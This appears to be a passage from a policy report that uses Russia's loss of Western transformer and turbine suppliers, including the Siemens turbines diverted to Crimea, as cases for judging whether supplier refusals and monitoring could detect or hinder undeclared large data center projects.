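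Leaving was also cheap for these companies. Russia accounted for 1 to 2 percent of ABB's revenue and about 2 percent of Schneider Electric's sales. Siemens Energy (2022) put the cost of closing its Russian activities at roughly €200 million, or 0.7 percent of a year's revenue. (Interfax's *Siemens Energy starts restructuring business in Russia* gives an expected loss of €400 million in "operating income", but this probably means revenue, since the whole company's adjusted earnings that year were €379 million.)

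A transformer maker could refuse a single suspicious data center at a similarly low cost, since five units for a gigawatt campus would bring in only about $19 million. Refusing every data center in a large country would cost much more, because these customers account for much of the industry's expected growth.

### What happened to transformer supply

In 2024 the trade magazine Рынок Электротехники (Electrical Equipment Market) questioned executives from the Russian transformer maker SVEL, the bushing maker Izolyator and ATF Group, also Russian companies. Their answers are some of the best evidence on Russian transformers. All three companies want customers to buy Russian equipment, so their admissions deserve more weight than their promises.

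Anton Tugolukov, SVEL's deputy general director, said that Russian factories could meet the country's demand for complete transformers but that delivery times were getting longer. Before the sanctions, engineers could make small changes to the previous transformer's design. By 2024 they often couldn't buy the insulating pressboard that the design called for, and other parts had disappeared from the market. They had to rework each model around substitutes, and every factory was short of people who could do this. Tugolukov attributed the delay to this redesign, not to the time it takes to build a transformer.

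The executives disagreed about how Russian transformers compared with imports. Evgeny Proskurin of ATF Group said the Russian ones were cheaper and often arrived sooner. Maxim Zagrebin of Izolyator acknowledged that some customers still bought abroad because Russian equipment was expensive and took a long time to arrive. He blamed the waits on the need to rebuild relations and transport links with foreign suppliers, for example in Asia. Zagrebin's account is more credible because it goes against his own interest.

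Sanctions may explain only part of the delay. The executives did not say how many weeks deliveries took, and customers elsewhere were also waiting longer. In the United States, which faced no embargo, the average wait grew by more than half between early 2022 and the end of 2023.

The withdrawal seems to have affected parts more than finished transformers. Tugolukov said that since 2022 the industry ministry had identified on-load tap changers, pressboard, radiators and high-voltage bushings as critical. He said a Russian tap changer was in the final stage of development and local suppliers had solved the shortage of materials for bushings. But he said all pressboard came from China, and a Russian pressboard factory was not due until 2027. He is an industry executive describing government-backed projects, so the completion dates may be optimistic.

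Losing a few parts slowed Russian factories that otherwise had what they needed, which suggests that a government could gain some leverage by restricting transformer inputs. But Chinese pressboard kept the factories working, so an embargo on inputs would need China's participation to do more than cause delays.

High-voltage switchgear is harder to assess. The plant in Samara that Schneider Electric gave up was Russia's largest manufacturer of electrical equipment from 0.4 to 220 kV, according to Interfax's *Putin permits sale of Schneider Electric's Samara plant to Russian investor*. It had lost money every year since 2014, so its new owner took on financial problems that predated the war. Russian manufacturers apparently wanted better domestic test facilities for equipment above 220 kV. Tugolukov described plans for a center to test equipment of up to 750 to 1,150 kV, but by 2024 the project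 had only a site and a completed feasibility study.

### Imports through other countries

Trade data provide independent evidence but are not detailed enough to isolate transformers. The Insider, a Russian investigative news outlet, found that by 2024 direct imports from countries that strictly applied sanctions had fallen below $200 million. Those countries, which include the EU members, Switzerland, the United States, Japan and South Korea, are home to every leading power transformer maker on the Commission's 2018 list except TBEA and China XD.

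Russia's imports from third countries rose in 2023 and collapsed in 2024 in nearly every sector The Insider examined. The exception was energy equipment, where imports continued to grow slightly. Traders may have rerouted some of this equipment from Western suppliers, but the third countries include Turkey, which has its own transformer makers. A Turkish transformer sold to Russia would appear in the same statistics as a German one resold by a Turkish dealer.

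For a monitor, these figures show that a supplier coalition can nearly eliminate direct sales by its own members, but the customer can still buy from suppliers outside the coalition.

### Gas turbines were harder to replace

Russia had more trouble replacing large gas turbines. When Siemens announced its departure, bne IntelliNews' *Siemens to wind down Russian operations* doubted that domestic firms could replace it, partly because two likely candidates relied on General Electric and Italy's Ansaldo Energia. Four years later, Pavel Maryshev, a director of Energiya Plyus, said that Russia's own new turbines were not yet in serial production and that the only alternative was to buy from China at a much higher price, according to www1.ru's *Without UEC turbines, Russia is forced to pay China* (2026).

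Turbines also need more support from their makers than transformers do. Turbine parts in the path of the hot gas wear out, while a transformer has few moving parts and can run for decades with modest maintenance. Refusing service would therefore put much less pressure on the owner of a transformer than on the owner of a turbine. In 2024, Russian companies were preparing to service the Western turbines that remained in the country, according to Realnoe Vremya's *Ammonia has Hitachi, Alabuga — GE*.

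### The turbines that went to Crimea

In an earlier case, Siemens tried to control where its equipment would go. In the summer of 2016 it delivered four gas turbines to Technopromexport, a Russian state-owned builder of power plants, for a project at Taman in southern Russia. EU sanctions prohibited companies from supplying energy projects in Crimea, which Russia had annexed in 2014, and the contract barred Technopromexport from moving the turbines there.

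Siemens told DW that it saw the first reliable signs of a possible breach in September 2016. Construction at Taman had stopped, and Siemens halted further deliveries, but the turbines were already in Russia. That month, President Putin promised a German minister that the turbines would not end up in Crimea, according to a German magazine report cited by The Jordan Times. Putin's spokesman declined to comment.

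Maskalevych, a Ukrainian author, suggested that Technopromexport's impending bankruptcy could offer another way around the contract. A bankrupt company's property goes up for sale, and according to the Kharkiv Human Rights Protection Group, Technopromexport's property included the four turbines, worth €167 million. A buyer might not have been bound by the promise to Siemens.

The breach became public in July 2017, when Reuters reported that the turbines were in Crimea, citing people with knowledge of the delivery, according to Daily Sabah's *Firm part-owned by Siemens hired to help install turbines in Crimea* (2017). Siemens denied supplying Crimea and said it would not install or service any turbines that a customer had rerouted there. But three sources told Reuters that a Russian firm, Interautomatika, was helping to install the turbines. Siemens owned 45.7 percent of the firm, according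 to UNIAN's *Firm part-owned by Siemens hired to help install turbines in Crimea*.

About two weeks after the first reports, Siemens said it had credible information that someone had modified all four turbines and moved them to Crimea. It suspended deliveries of power equipment to Russian state companies, ended a license agreement and decided to sell a minority stake in a Russian firm, probably Interautomatika (The Moscow Times' *Siemens cuts ties with Russian state companies over Crimea breach*, 2017). Siemens also offered to buy the turbines back and asked a Moscow court to order their return to the original site, according to Akin Gump's *Russia Sanctions*. Technopromexport acknowledged supplying "modernized" turbines to the project in Crimea (Hromadske's *Russian Company Admits Supplying Siemens Turbines to Annexed Crimea*).

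The contract gave Siemens grounds to sue but no physical control over the turbines after delivery. Siemens could also threaten to refuse installation and service, but this threat was weak because other firms could do the work. A transformer maker would be in a similar position if a customer promised to use five units at a steelworks and then installed them at a data center. The transformers' voltages would limit where the customer could move them, but a common design would still suit many sites.

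The lack of construction at the declared site gave Siemens one useful clue before the story broke. An observer could make the same check for transformers with satellite images, looking for the foundations before the delivery date and the units afterward. If they never appeared, the observer would know something was wrong but not where the transformers had gone. In the Crimean case, that information came from people who knew about the delivery.

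### What the firms could no longer see

After leaving Russia, the suppliers almost certainly lost most of their ability to observe customers there. Hitachi Energy said that it would end all activities related to Russia and deal with its former business only as an independent company. The Voronezh plant's new orders go to Inter RAO. Until June 2023, General Electric's service contracts probably gave it some idea of which turbines were running and which needed repairs. Siemens had noticed the halt at Taman while it still had deliveries to make, but a company without Russian customers no longer has that opportunity.

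The Western suppliers' old sales records are still somewhat useful. A transformer that Siemens sold to a Russian utility in 2015 may still be in use in 2055, and Siemens Energy, which took over that business, should know its capacity, voltages and original site. But the records don't cover transformers built since the suppliers left, and they become less reliable as owners move or replace units. It is also unclear how much any of these firms ever told their governments, so the governments may have lost little information when the firms left.

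Some of the information about Russian transformer production has moved to China. If Russian factories buy all their pressboard there, Chinese exporters' sales roughly indicate how much transformer insulation Russia uses. A Western observer would need Chinese customs data or a source at an exporter to learn those sales figures.

A government that wants both visibility and leverage should gather suppliers' records before asking them to refuse anyone, because a refused customer has every reason to buy from makers that don't report. General Electric's early policy of refusing new business while servicing existing equipment was a compromise, since it kept the company in contact with its customers but also helped them generate power. The same policy would reveal less with transformers because service visits are rarer.

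### How a data center builder differs from Russia

Russia had transformer factories, trained engineers and a ministry that could organize the search for substitutes, but it had to maintain a whole grid and replace suppliers for an entire industry. A private data center builder has none of those resources, but it needs only about five transformers for a gigawatt campus, so one willing factory would be enough, and that factory could be in China. If the builder bought finished transformers from TBEA, it would also avoid the redesign that has delayed Russian makers.

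Delay would hurt a private builder more. If a maker cancelled delivery just before shipment and the builder had to wait another 128 weeks, the delay would cost roughly $420 million at the monthly rate Maddox Industrial Transformer cites. The builder could reduce that cost by paying for an earlier production slot or renting temporary units, as the developers at Abilene did. A refusal at the time of the order would cost the builder much less, because it would not yet have planned the rest of the site around a delivery date.

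To refuse a sale, a maker must also know whom to refuse. Western companies could easily identify their Russian customers, but the builder of an undeclared data center can order through a contractor or claim to be equipping a factory. The Crimean case suggests that a written promise about the destination would not be enough for the maker to know where a transformer is really going.

A state that builds its own data centers may be in a stronger position than Russia was. China has more transformer factories and makes its own electrical steel, tap changers and pressboard, so a Western withdrawal would probably slow China less than it slowed Russia. A country without a transformer industry would be more exposed, but only if Chinese, Indian and Turkish makers also refused to sell to it.
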